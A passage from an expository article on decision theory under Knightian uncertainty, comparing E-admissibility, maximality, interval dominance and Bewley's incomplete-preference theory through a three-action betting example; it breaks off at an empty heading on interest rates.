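# Ruling out actions under Knightian uncertainty: decision rules for a set of plausible models

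## Knightian uncertainty and sets of models

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on facts the agent does not know. In the standard method, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number to how good each outcome would be. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. This method fails when the agent cannot arrive at the probabilities. An agent under Knightian uncertainty has several probability models that all look plausible and no justified way to choose one.

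Such an agent can still reject some actions. It has little reason to take an action if a single alternative does better on every plausible model. Most choices are less clear-cut, and decision theorists have proposed competing rules for which actions the agent should rule out. The rules share a few concepts, and an example with three actions and one uncertain event is enough to show nearly all of their disagreements.

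### Risk and uncertainty in Knight

Knight (1921) drew the distinction behind the name as part of a theory of profit. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* uses "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. Knight wanted to explain why firms earn profits when perfect competition should push prices down to costs. He rejected other economists' answer that profit rewards the bearing of risk, because firms can treat a measurable risk like any other cost. A champagne producer, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and charges customers for the loss. The owner of a single building cannot do the same with fire, but an insurer can pool the risks of many owners and charge each a premium. Knight therefore attributed profit to the uncertainty that no one can pool away.

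Knight sorted probability judgements by how people reach them. The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die can be calculated without throwing it. The chance of a fire can't be calculated this way, so an insurer works it out from a table of past cases. Knight called a third kind of judgement "estimates", where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer can do some calculation, but his situation is so nearly unique that no table of similar cases would give the chance that his judgement is mistaken. Knight allowed for every gradation between the insurer's case and the manufacturer's, because no two buildings have quite the same risk of fire and hardly any business decision lacks all precedent.

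The claim that unmeasurable uncertainty calls for a different decision rule comes from later decision theorists, who used Knight's distinction in a way he had not intended. Knight held that when a person faces a single, isolated choice, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act, because they turn their opinion into something like odds and act on those. He added that sensible people seldom treat a choice as wholly isolated.

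The meaning of "Knightian uncertainty" has also widened. Knight considered a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, and concluded that if the man had to bet, he would have to treat the colours as equally likely. Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, distinguishes this ignorance, where the odds exist and somebody could find them out, from the manufacturer's true uncertainty. The economist Daniel Ellsberg later called the urn kind "ambiguity". Economists now often use "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" interchangeably, as Hill (2018) notes in his survey of the field, *Decision under Uncertainty*. The wider usage causes no problem when deciding which actions to rule out, because the rules require only that the agent has several models and no good reason to prefer one.

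### States, actions and models

A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts might turn out. An *action* is an option that yields a known utility in each possible state, and the *menu* is the set of actions available in a given choice. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. Utilities rank outcomes and also determine how the agent values gambles with known chances, so a sure utility of 0.4 is worth as much to the agent as a 40% chance of 1 and a 60% chance of 0. The agent is uncertain only about which state is the true one.

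A *model* is one probability function over the states: it assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The *expected utility* of an action on a model is the average of the action's utilities, weighted by that model's probabilities. If m is the model and u(A, s) is the utility of action A in state s, then

EUₘ(A) = Σₛ m(s) × u(A, s).

The usual set-up also assumes that the chosen action does not affect which state occurs. This holds for a bet on tomorrow's rain but not for a decision to stop smoking, where the state is the person's future health.

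The *model set* contains every model the agent finds plausible. Ordinary expected utility theory is the special case in which the set has one member. At the other extreme, the set of an agent who knows nothing about the states would contain every possible probability function. Even that agent can discard an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in some, because this comparison doesn't use probabilities.

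*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example that shows why an agent should not simply pick one model. The agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads, q, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of the available actions are a heads bet, which pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails; a tails bet, which pays the reverse; and a compromise, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Their expected utilities are 4q, 4 − 4q and 2 + q. Of the three, the tails bet has the highest expected utility when q is below 2/5, the compromise when q is between 2/5 and 2/3, and the heads bet when q is above 2/3. All three intervals overlap the range the agent considers possible, so an agent who picked a value of q would also be picking the action, with no evidence to support that choice.

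### Where a model set comes from

Bounds on probabilities are the simplest source of a set of models. For example, the agent may have evidence that heads is between 28% and 70% likely. The set then contains every probability function that respects both limits. More generally, Troffaes builds his sets from lower limits on the expected utility of various gambles. As the agent learns more, the limits tighten and the set shrinks.

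Sets of models also arise from disagreement. Two geologists may give different probabilities for an earthquake, and the person who has to act cannot tell which of them is the better judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a committee in which each member holds one probability function and the committee as a whole represents a single person's beliefs. This picture fits the geologists' case and helps with the others. Rival scientific models raise much the same problem. Seamus Bradley's thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty gives the example of flood defences, which engineers must design before anyone knows how floods will be distributed in future. If several hydrological models fit the record and imply different chances of a severe flood, the engineers are left with a set of models.

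Sometimes a set is needed only because a person cannot settle on a single probability. A careful person asked whether a new government will last its term may be willing to say "more likely than not" but not 0.63. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that more thought need not produce an exact number, since reflection cannot make up for a lack of information. This last source of sets is also the most awkward, because someone who cannot defend 0.63 may have just as much trouble defending 0.55 as the exact lower end of the plausible range.

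Different fields use different names for the set, but the mathematical object is the same. Philosophers call it a "credal set" (Isaac Levi's term) or a "representor" (Bas van Fraassen's). Economists call it "multiple priors", and statisticians study it under the name "imprecise probabilities".

A set of models differs from an average of its members. Suppose the agent with the coin gives equal weight to the two extreme models, 0.28 and 0.70. The average is 0.49, and the compromise ranks highest. If the lower model gets three quarters of the weight, the average is 0.385 and the tails bet ranks highest instead. The agent therefore needs weights before an average can determine the choice, and an agent with no reason to prefer one model to another has no obvious reason to choose particular weights. Averaging also discards information. Knight's ignorant man at the urn and a second man who has counted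 equal numbers of red and black balls would both arrive at a probability of one half, and only the set represents the difference in what they know. Whether that difference should affect what they do is a separate question, and some theorists favour weighting the models.

### An example with three actions

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simple example. It has one uncertain event, E, and so two states, one in which E happens and one in which it does not. The menu has three actions. F is a bet on E, G is a bet against E, and H pays a fixed amount either way. The agent regards only the probabilities p of E from 0.25 to 0.75, inclusive, as plausible.

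| Action | Utility if E happens | Utility if E does not happen | Expected utility | Range over the model set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | p | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| H | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

F and G have the same range, but the range doesn't show how the two actions compare under each model. When p is 0.25, F is at its worst and G is at its best, and when p is 0.75 the reverse is true. Some decision rules take this into account because they compare actions one model at a time, while others use only the ends of each range.

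One action *unanimously dominates* another if it has higher expected utility on every model in the set. Two actions are *incomparable* if neither unanimously dominates the other and they are not equal on every model. F and G are incomparable because F has higher expected utility when p is above 0.5 and G does when p is below 0.5. Calling them incomparable is a weaker claim than calling them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus added to F would make F better. But if 0.01 is added to both of F's payoffs, G still has higher expected utility when p is 0.25.

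Besides taking F, G or H outright, the agent may be able to take a *mixed action*, which is a plan to choose among actions by a lottery with known chances, such as the toss of a fair coin. Its expected utility on a model is the average of the actions' expected utilities, weighted by the chances in the lottery. Choosing between F and H by a fair coin toss, for instance, has an expected utility of 0.5p + 0.2. The chances in the lottery are risk in Knight's sense, even though p is not. Whether the menu includes mixed actions depends on the situation, and the table above leaves them out.

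A set of models is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 is convex, but a set containing only 0.25 and 0.75 is not, because it lacks the values in between. Bounds on probabilities always give a convex set, but the opinions of disagreeing experts need not. If one expert says 0.25 and the other says 0.75, it is not obvious that the listener should find 0.5 plausible when neither expert does. Convexity can affect whether an action is best on any model in the set. In the coin example, the compromise is best only when q is between 2/5 and 2/3. If the agent's set contains only 0.28 and 0.70, the compromise is not best on either model, but it is best on many models in the full interval from 0.28 to 0.70.

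### Two readings of "no plausible model supports it"

To *eliminate* an action is to declare it impermissible given the menu and the model set. The actions that a rule does not eliminate are its *surviving* actions. A natural rule is to eliminate an action when "no plausible model supports it", but this phrase has two meanings.

It may mean that the action is best on no model, so that for each model in the set, some rival on the menu has higher expected utility. That rival can differ from model to model. Or it may mean that a single rival has higher expected utility on every model, in which case the rival unanimously dominates the action. In terms of the committee, the first reading requires only that no member ranks the action top, while the second requires that all members prefer the same alternative to it.

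The two readings differ in the order of "every" and "some". On the first, every model has some better rival, possibly a different one for each model, while on the second, a single rival is better on every model. Anything that satisfies the second condition also satisfies the first, but not vice versa. For example, a runner can lose every race in a season without any one opponent finishing ahead of her every time.

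The two readings coincide when the menu has only two actions, because each action then has only one rival. They also coincide when the set has only one model, so the distinction doesn't arise in ordinary expected utility theory. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues treat the readings as rival ways of extending expected utility to a set of probabilities. E-admissibility eliminates every action that is best on no model, while maximality eliminates an action only when a single rival beats it on every model. The two rules can give different results when there are at least three actions and at least two models. They do so here, because H is eliminated only by E-admissibility.

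## Eliminating an action that is best on no model: E-admissibility

E-admissibility keeps only the actions that are best on at least one model. Formally, action A survives from menu S, given model set M, when

some model m in M gives EUₘ(A) ≥ EUₘ(B) for every action B in S.

An action survives if it is best, or tied for best, on at least one model. Troffaes constructs the same set of survivors by maximising expected utility on each model separately and taking the union of the results. Evidence that rules out models can remove actions from this set but never add any. If the agent choosing among F, G and H learned that p was at least 0.55, only F would remain.

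Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, named the rule and set it out in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and again in a 1980 book. The idea is older. Troffaes also credits the statistician I. J. Good, and Seidenfeld finds a precursor in L. J. Savage's treatment of group decisions, where the members' differing probabilities correspond to the models.

The definition needs a small change if some model gives a state zero probability. Suppose the agent's set includes p = 1, and the menu contains both F and an action that pays 1 if E happens and −5 if it does not. The two actions tie for best on that model, so the second is not eliminated, although it is never better than F and may be much worse. Troffaes avoids this by first removing any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The problem does not arise when p ranges from 0.25 to 0.75.

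### Testing an action by linear programming

An action passes the test if it does at least as well as every rival on at least one model in the set. F passes because it does at least as well as G and H for any p from 0.5 to 0.75. G passes because it does at least as well as F and H for any p from 0.25 to 0.5. H does at least as well as F only if p is at most 0.4, and at least as well as G only if 1 − p is at most 0.4, which requires p to be at least 0.6. No p satisfies both conditions, so the rule eliminates H.

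With many states, the search needs a computer. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, turn it into a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states. One group of constraints requires the action to do at least as well as each rival, and another keeps the probabilities within the agent's bounds. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the program maximizes their sum, z, up to a limit of 1. The action survives if and only if z reaches 1, because the solution is then a model in the set on which the action is best.

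Here is the test for H, with x as the weight on E and y as the weight on its not happening:

- H matches F: 0.4(x + y) ≥ x
- H matches G: 0.4(x + y) ≥ y

Adding the two lines gives 0.8(x + y) ≥ x + y, which can hold only if both weights are zero. The agent's bounds require x to be at least 0.25, so the program has no solution. H would fail even if the agent found every p from 0 to 1 plausible. A sure payment survives on this menu only if it is worth at least 0.5.

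Checking a menu of n actions takes n such programs. Lotteries among the actions require no extra programs, because on any one model a lottery's expected utility is an average of its actions' expected utilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. The method assumes that a finite list of bounds describes the model set. If the agent instead has a short list of separate models, such as five hydrological forecasts, it is simpler to find the best action on each.

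E-admissibility can eliminate an action like H even when the example is not symmetric. Troffaes includes a sure payment of 2.35 in his coin problem. The tails bet beats 2.35 whenever the probability of heads is below 0.4125, and the compromise beats it whenever the probability is above 0.35. Together these ranges cover every probability, so the sure payment is best on no model and is eliminated.

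### Levi's argument

Levi's defence of the rule starts from a view of what the models in the set represent. Those he calls strict Bayesians hold that a rational agent is committed to one exact probability for each event, even if the agent cannot work out what it is. On this view, an agent who reports a range for p is like someone who knows that a table has an exact length but has only a rough idea of it. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls this imprecision and distinguishes it from indeterminacy. An agent with indeterminate probabilities may know their own mind perfectly well, but has considered the evidence and found that it does not justify rejecting all but one of the models.

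The models that such an agent keeps are *permissible*, meaning that the agent may use any of them to calculate expected utilities. In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) argues that they are not candidates for the truth. He uses the example of Miss Julie, a character from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who is considering a bet on a tennis match. Suppose Miss Julie believes that the correct probability for her to use is either 0.9 or 0.1 but does not know which. She should then assign some probability x to 0.9 being correct, and by the rules of probability her overall probability is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). Unless x is 0 or 1, which would mean she was never in doubt, this number is neither 0.9 nor 0.1, so she ought to bet with a probability that she had already ruled out.

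Levi accepts that an agent can be uncertain about objective chances. A coin's tendency to land heads and the frequency of floods are facts that a person can be wrong about. An agent may think each of several claims about the chances is possibly true, and if the agent has good grounds for weighting those claims, the weights yield a single probability for the outcome. Often the agent has no such grounds. In one version of the tennis case, Miss Julie knows nothing about the players' abilities and allows a range of weightings over the possible chances. Her probability that the first player wins ranges from 3/8 to 5/8, depending on the weighting. She is unsure which claim about the chances is true, but the weightings are permissible or impermissible, not true or false.

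Probabilities bear on a decision through expected utility. If an agent may use a model, the agent may take the action that has the highest expected utility on that model, because expected utility has not ruled it out. This justification does not extend to an action that is best on no permissible model. An agent who suspends judgement among the models leaves open several ways of evaluating the menu, and H is not best on any of them. Levi compares judging such an action admissible to judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, and holds that one should never do either.

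The comparison illustrates the view but does not quite prove it, because it assumes that an action should be kept only if it is best on some evaluation. An agent who compares actions only two at a time, as maximality does, would not accept this assumption. Levi keeps the requirement because he wants to give up as little of the Bayesian theory as possible. He no longer requires a single model, but he still requires that whatever one does should maximise expected utility on a model one accepts. A strict Bayesian would also rule out H, since no exact probability the agent might have makes H best.

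Between F and H alone, H is best when p is at most 0.4, and between G and H alone, it is best when p is at least 0.6. No single p meets both conditions, so a strict Bayesian cannot be willing to take H in both choices. Levi's agent can, but must then refuse H when all three actions are available. This violates a familiar consistency condition, which says that an action acceptable in each of several menus stays acceptable when the menus are combined. Levi thinks the condition suits only agents who can rank all their options. Taking H over F commits his agent only to the view that H is at least as good as F on some permissible model.

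### Security as a second test

E-admissibility often leaves more than one action. Levi proposes a series of tests, each applied only to the actions that passed the one before. The test after expected utility selects actions that keep the agent's options open, which he thinks rarely matters in gambling. The last test compares the remaining actions by their *security level*, a measure of how badly each could turn out, and keeps the most secure.

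In the tennis case, Miss Julie can pay a price P for a bet that returns 1 if the first player wins, and her probabilities for that win range from 3/8 to 5/8. If P is below 3/8, only accepting is E-admissible, and if P is above 5/8, only refusing is. For prices in between, both actions are E-admissible, and the security test favors refusing because she could lose P by accepting but loses nothing by refusing.

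Levi holds that rationality does not require any particular measure of security. The agent might use the worst payoff in any state, or the lowest expected utility across the possible values of the chance. If Miss Julie knew that the first player's chance of winning was between 0.1 and 0.9, the security level of the bet would be −P by the first method and 0.1 − P by the second. The choice of method reflects what the agent cares about. An agent may also use some other secondary test, or none.

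The second test cannot choose between F and G, because each has a worst payoff of 0 and a lowest expected utility of 0.25. Levi also considers breaking ties by the second-worst outcome, but that outcome is 1 for both actions. The tie comes from the symmetry of the example, and almost any change would break it. If p ranged from 0.3 to 0.75, F would have the higher security level and the test would select it. Adding 0.01 to both of F's payoffs would have the same effect, although F and G would still be incomparable in expected utility.

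H has a higher security level than F or G, at 0.4, but the first test eliminates it before security is considered. Applying the tests in this order has the odd consequence that adding an action to the menu can make a forbidden action permissible. When the menu is just F and H, both are E-admissible and security selects H, so the agent may not take F. When G is added, H fails the first test and F becomes permissible. Levi accepts this too, as a result of having no overall ranking to choose by. He once allowed exceptions to the first test but gave them up after criticism from Seidenfeld. His settled view requires E-admissibility whatever secondary test the agent adopts.

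### Whether H is a sensible hedge

Many people would still take H. F and G might each have an expected utility of only 0.25, while H is worth 0.4 whatever the agent thinks about E. Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommend the action whose lowest expected utility is highest, which here is H.

An action can be a good choice without being best in any state, but this does not support choosing H. A sure payment of 0.6 is never best in hindsight, since either F or G pays 1, yet it has the highest expected utility when p is 0.5. It is a good choice because it is best under some weighting of the *states*, whereas H is not best under any weighting of the *models*. An average of several values of p is another value of p, and H is not best on any. More generally, if the model set is convex, E-admissibility never eliminates an action that is best under some weighting of the models, because the weighted average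 is itself a member of the set.

Levi requires the set of models to be convex. The argument is stronger without this requirement. If the coin agent's set held only the two extreme models, the rule would eliminate the compromise, even though an equal weighting of those models favours it. A decision-maker who applies the rule to two experts' opinions, without mixtures of them, may therefore eliminate a hedge that any moderate weighting of those opinions supports.

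H has no support of this kind, so its defenders must value the guarantee for its own sake. Levi answers them with an example that has the same structure. One bet wins $55 if an event happens and loses $45 if it does not. A second bet has the payoffs reversed, and the agent can also abstain at no cost. Every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible. The first bet has a positive expectation above 0.45 and the second has one below 0.55, so at every probability at least one of them beats abstaining, and E-admissibility rules abstaining out. If each bet is $10 worse, winning $45 or losing $55, both have negative expectations between 0.45 and 0.55. Abstaining is best at those probabilities, so E-admissibility allows it. E-admissibility therefore excludes a hedge only when it is best on no plausible model. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule recommends abstaining in both cases.

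Levi adds that eliminating the hedge does not mean it is worse than either bet, because the three options remain incomparable in expected utility. He also doesn't think that appealing to security means being pessimistic about the probabilities, because the agent considers security only when the probabilities can't narrow the choice any further.

Levi and his opponents still disagree about whether a guarantee should count from the start or only after expected utility has been applied, as Levi holds. His example does not refute someone who would give up some expected utility on every model for a guaranteed minimum. But H is the worst action for every p between 0.4 and 0.6, and if the agent can toss a fair coin between F and G, the toss has higher expected utility than H on every model.

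### What the axioms forbid

Another way to assess a rule is to find conditions that it alone satisfies and ask whether they are reasonable. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, does this for E-admissibility and maximality together. He starts from a *choice function*, which takes any finite menu of actions and returns those that survive. It need not involve probabilities. When an agent rejects an action, De Bock takes the agent to be convinced that the menu contains a better one, perhaps without knowing which. One action is better than another if the agent would pay some positive price to get it instead.

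| Condition | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Translation invariance | Changing a verdict because every action on the menu gains the same extra payoffs |
| Coherence: sure gains | Keeping an action when a rival pays more in every state by at least some fixed amount |
| Coherence: combinations | Wanting each of two swaps and not wanting both together |
| Coherence: larger menus | Restoring a rejected action by adding more actions to the menu |
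| Archimedean condition | Preferring one action to another so slightly that no price, however small, would be worth paying |
| Mixing | Keeping an action when a combination of swaps to its rivals is worth having, on the ground that no single swap is |
| Binary choice | Rejecting an action that would survive against each rival alone |

E-admissibility and maximality both satisfy every condition down to the Archimedean one, but they differ on the last two, mixing and binary choice. De Bock proves that a choice function satisfies the shared conditions and mixing if and only if it is E-admissibility for some set of models. Replacing mixing with binary choice gives maximality. A choice function can satisfy both mixing and binary choice only if its model set has a single member, which makes it ordinary expected utility.

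The two conditions conflict over H. Swapping H for F changes the agent's payoff by +0.6 if E happens and −0.4 if it does not. Swapping H for G changes it by −0.4 if E happens and +0.6 if it does not. Neither swap is an improvement on every model, but together they gain the agent 0.2 in either state, which is certainly worth having. Mixing then requires that at least one of the two swaps be worth making, so H must be eliminated. Binary choice requires H to stay, because H survives against F alone and against G alone.

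For an agent with one model, the mixing condition follows from arithmetic, since two numbers with a positive sum cannot both be zero or less. With several models, the same arithmetic applies on each model, but the worthwhile swap may be to F on one and to G on another. The condition will seem obvious to someone who thinks it enough that each model favours *some* swap, but not to someone who wants to know which swap it is. The axioms therefore give no independent reason to prefer E-admissibility, but they narrow the disagreement to one condition.

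An earlier, stronger version of the Archimedean condition required the agent to name an amount that could be deducted from the payoff of some swap and still leave it worth making. De Bock points out that this excludes an agent who is sure only that a coin is not fair. Such an agent considers every probability of heads except one half plausible, and no fixed amount is small enough for all the probabilities close to one half. De Bock's weaker version requires only that some such amount exist, whether or not the agent knows it.

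Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* (2010), had earlier given axioms for choice functions for problems where an action's result in each state is a lottery over prizes. They did not assume the utilities were known in advance, so their axioms lead to a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a utility function. Within a pair, a prize's utility may vary very slightly from state to state. Further conditions give all the pairs the same utility. De Bock begins with payoffs already measured in utility and so needs only a set of models.

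### Working from past rejections

An adviser's only evidence about an agent's models may be the actions the agent has rejected before. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, show how to apply E-admissibility to a new menu using that evidence. Each item in the record is a menu together with the actions the agent definitely rejected from it. A record of only what the agent chose is not enough, because an agent who chooses F may regard G as equally permissible.

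An agent's rejections limit which models can be in its set. If the agent follows E-admissibility, then on every model in the set, each rejected action must have lower expected utility than some action the agent kept. Suppose the agent was offered F, G and a sure 0.6, and rejected only the sure payment. Then on every model p is either above 0.6, where F is better than the sure payment, or below 0.4, where G is. The set has models in both ranges but none between them, so it is not convex. If the agent is then offered F, G and a sure 0.55, the adviser can eliminate the sure payment, because it is best only when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the earlier rejection excludes those values.

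Decadt and colleagues keep every model that fits the agent's record of past rejections. A larger set of models eliminates fewer actions, so the adviser rejects only what those past rejections imply. Their example has three states. The agent's record implies that state 1 is more probable than state 3, that states 2 and 3 each have a probability above 10%, and that either state 3 is below 30% or state 2 is below 20%. The new menu contains two gambles and the option of doing nothing. Doing nothing is best only if state 2 has a probability of at least 25% and state 3 of at least a third. This contradicts both halves of the "either ... or" condition, so the rule eliminates doing nothing and keeps both gambles.

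The algorithm splits each "or" into separate cases by picking, for every rejected action, one unrejected action as the one that beat it. Each full set of picks turns the record into a list of linear inequalities, and a linear program checks whether any model satisfies them and also makes the new action best. The action is kept if at least one set of picks passes this check. Ten rejected actions with three possible winners each require up to 59,049 programs for every action on the new menu. If only one action on each past menu was left unrejected, one program per new action is enough.

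The same check can show that no model fits a person's choices. Suppose someone is offered F, G and H, chooses the hedge H, and firmly rejects the other two. H beats F only if p is below 0.4, and beats G only if p is above 0.6, so H is not best on any model. This means no set of models makes H E-admissible, and the person must be following some other rule.

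## Eliminating an action only when one rival beats it on every model

Maximality eliminates an action only if a single rival on the menu unanimously dominates it. Action A survives from menu S, given model set M, when

for every action B in S, some model m in M gives EUₘ(A) ≥ EUₘ(B).

The model may be a different one for each rival, whereas E-admissibility requires the same model for all of them.

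H passes this weaker test. F's expected utility minus H's is p − 0.4, which is −0.15 when p is 0.25, so F does not beat H on every model. G's minus H's is 0.6 − p, which is −0.15 when p is 0.75, so G does not either. Maximality also keeps F and G. More generally, a sure payment offered alongside F and G survives maximality if it is worth at least 0.25, half the minimum that E-admissibility requires.

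The rule rests on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimal and maximal options. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if the chooser prefers no alternative to it. The optimal and maximal options are the same when the chooser can rank all the options, but otherwise there may be several maximal options and no optimal one. The statistician Peter Walley applied maximality to sets of probabilities in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

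### The case for maximality

The argument for the rule is that an agent who finds several models plausible has good reason to prefer one action to another only if the first is better on all of them. To prefer F to H, the agent would have to disregard the models on which p is below 0.4, and to prefer G to H, those on which p is above 0.6. The agent has no evidence against either group. So there is no available action that the agent ought to prefer to H, and on this view taking H is permissible.

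Levi would reply that H is not best on any model the agent may use. Walley's answer depends on a different account of the models. He started from the agent's dispositions to trade, and took the set of models to summarise which gambles the agent would swap for which others. No single model in the set has to be a view the agent could adopt. So if the agent is unwilling to swap H for F or for G, H does not also have to be best on some model. This account suits a person who cannot settle on a number for p. It suits the engineers with several flood forecasts less well, because each forecast is a separate hypothesis about the river, and it makes sense to ask which defence would be best if that forecast were right.

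Under maximality, H survives against F alone, against G alone, and when all three actions are available. Levi had to accept that his rule eliminates H in the last case. Maximality also always leaves at least one action on a finite menu. If every action had a rival that beat it on every model, then moving from each action to the rival that beats it would eventually lead back to an earlier action, which would have to be better than itself.

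Making the set of models convex doesn't change which actions maximality rules out, because an action that beats another on two models also beats it on every weighted average of the two. Someone whose experts give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 can therefore apply maximality without deciding whether 0.5 is also plausible. When bounds define the set, a linear program can find the model on which a given rival does worst relative to the action being tested. If the rival is still ahead on that model, it dominates. Testing n actions may take n(n − 1) of these programs, compared with n for E-admissibility. Critics more often object that maximality permits too many actions.

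### Interval dominance

*Interval dominance* eliminates even fewer actions. It rules out an action only if the action's highest expected utility over the model set is below some rival's lowest. Because it compares only the ends of each range, it can keep an action that a rival beats on every model.

Suppose the menu also contains F′, whose utility is 0.05 lower than F's in each state. F unanimously dominates F′, so maximality eliminates F′. Interval dominance does not. The expected utility of F′ runs from 0.20 to 0.70, which overlaps F's range of 0.25 to 0.75, so F cannot eliminate it. H cannot either, because 0.4 is also below 0.70. Under interval dominance, F could eliminate a copy of itself only if the copy's utility were more than 0.5 lower in each state.

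This is a serious fault, because an agent can see that F is better than F′ without using any probabilities. Interval dominance compares F when p is 0.25 with F′ when p is 0.75, although both actions depend on the same p. The rule is still useful as a first pass over a long menu, because it needs only two numbers for each action and eliminates nothing that maximality would keep.

Interval dominance may also describe some people's behaviour. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) models a person who ranks one gamble above another only if the first's worst case is better than the second's best case. The paper links the model to experiments in which people violated state-by-state dominance, the principle that would lead them to choose F over F′.

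The three rules are nested. An E-admissible action is best on some model, so no rival can beat it on every model, and it is therefore maximal. If interval dominance eliminates an action, some rival's lowest expected utility is above that action's highest. That rival beats it on every model, so maximality eliminates it too. A menu with F′ and a sure payment of 0.2 added to the original three actions separates the rules:

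| Action | Range of expected utility | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.25 to 0.75 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| G | 0.25 to 0.75 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| H | 0.4 | eliminates | keeps | keeps |
| F′ | 0.20 to 0.70 | eliminates | eliminates | keeps |
| Sure 0.2 | 0.2 | eliminates | eliminates | eliminates |

### Bewley's Knightian decision theory

The rules so far take the model set as given. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Truman Bewley (2002) instead derives the set from a person's preferences. He drops one axiom of expected utility theory, *completeness*, which says that for any two gambles a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Bewley sees no normative justification for this axiom when probabilities are unknown. In his view, people are rational if they do the best they can to further their own interests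 and values. If those give a person no preference between two gambles, choosing either one does not go against them.

He keeps the rest of the standard theory. In the version with payoffs already measured in utility, his main assumptions are:

- A gamble is better than another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some state.
- Preference is transitive, and nobody prefers a gamble to itself.
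- A sufficiently small change in a gamble does not overturn a strict preference.
- Mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the person prefers. This is the *independence* axiom.
- If an event has a known chance, the person values a bet on it at that chance.

Bewley adds a condition that relates preferences before and after learning an event. He proves that a person who satisfies all these conditions has a convex set of models and prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first unanimously dominates the second. If the person's preferences are also complete, the set contains only one model.

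The proof uses the state-by-state gains from swapping one gamble for another. By independence, whether an agent prefers x to y depends only on the difference x − y, so the set of all gains the agent would welcome describes every preference. The axioms also imply that sums and positive multiples of welcome gains are welcome. The set is therefore a cone, and planes through the origin mark out its boundary. The coefficients of each plane, rescaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities in one model. In the example, the swap of H for F lies outside the cone because its expected gain, p − 0.4, is negative for some p in the agent's range.

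As *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) points out, the size of the set then measures both how much ambiguity the person perceives and how incomplete their preferences are. Bewley's transitivity assumption is also questionable. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a wider class of preferences that may violate both completeness and transitivity, and interprets them as those of a person with several selves in mind. Without transitivity, preferences can form a cycle, so a menu may have no maximal action.

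Incomplete preferences also affect the prices at which people trade. If a ticket pays 1 when E happens, the agent in the example would buy it only for less than 0.25 and sell it only for more than 0.75. At any price in between, neither buying nor selling has a positive expected gain on every model. Two people will therefore bet against each other on E only if one's lowest probability for E is above the other's highest.

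Under the standard theory, any difference between two people's probabilities should be enough for them to bet. Bewley argues that his theory fits ordinary life better, since people often disagree about decisions but rarely bet outside casinos and racetracks. He suggests it might also explain why some insurance markets do not exist and why wages are slow to change, though he calls these ideas speculation.

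### Inertia

Bewley assumes that an agent chooses a plan that no other available plan dominates, which is maximality applied to whole plans. If the agent instead applies maximality to each choice separately, a series of permissible swaps can leave it worse off. Suppose the agent holds F and someone offers G in exchange. The two are incomparable, so the agent may accept. If someone then offers F′ for G, the agent may accept again, because those two are also incomparable. The agent now holds F′, which pays 0.05 less than F whatever happens.

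Bewley prevents this with an *inertia assumption*, under which a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better on every model. The agent who holds F refuses G and so never reaches F′. Inertia also makes the choice depend on the starting point. An agent who begins with H keeps it when offered F and G, although E-admissibility forbids choosing H when all three are available. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets, offered one after the other, that together guarantee a gain. Under inertia, an agent with a wide enough range of probabilities would refuse both and miss the gain.

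The status quo can be hard to identify. If a person planned for every contingency at the start of life, nothing would count as a new alternative. Bewley therefore offers three versions of inertia. In the first, new alternatives come as a complete surprise, and the person leaves the existing plan only for one that dominates it. In the second, the person expects new alternatives but plans to use them only when doing so is better on every model. Bewley proves that an undominated plan of this kind exists if the uncertainties affecting each new set of choices are independent of those affecting the others. The third, looser version describes people who cannot plan for everything and stick to rough plans until they see an improvement.

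Bewley claims only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. One of his examples shows that the looser version can conflict with full rationality. A person borrows money now and will repay it from a future income of 3 or 5. The chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. There is a small chance that someone will later offer insurance against the lower income. If the person ignores this possibility when deciding how much to borrow, buying the insurance later is not an improvement on every model, so inertia forbids it. But a plan to borrow slightly more and buy the insurance if offered would have been better on every model, however small the chance of the offer. Bewley therefore defends the looser version as something a sensible person with limited foresight might adopt.

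### Interest rates under Bewley's rule

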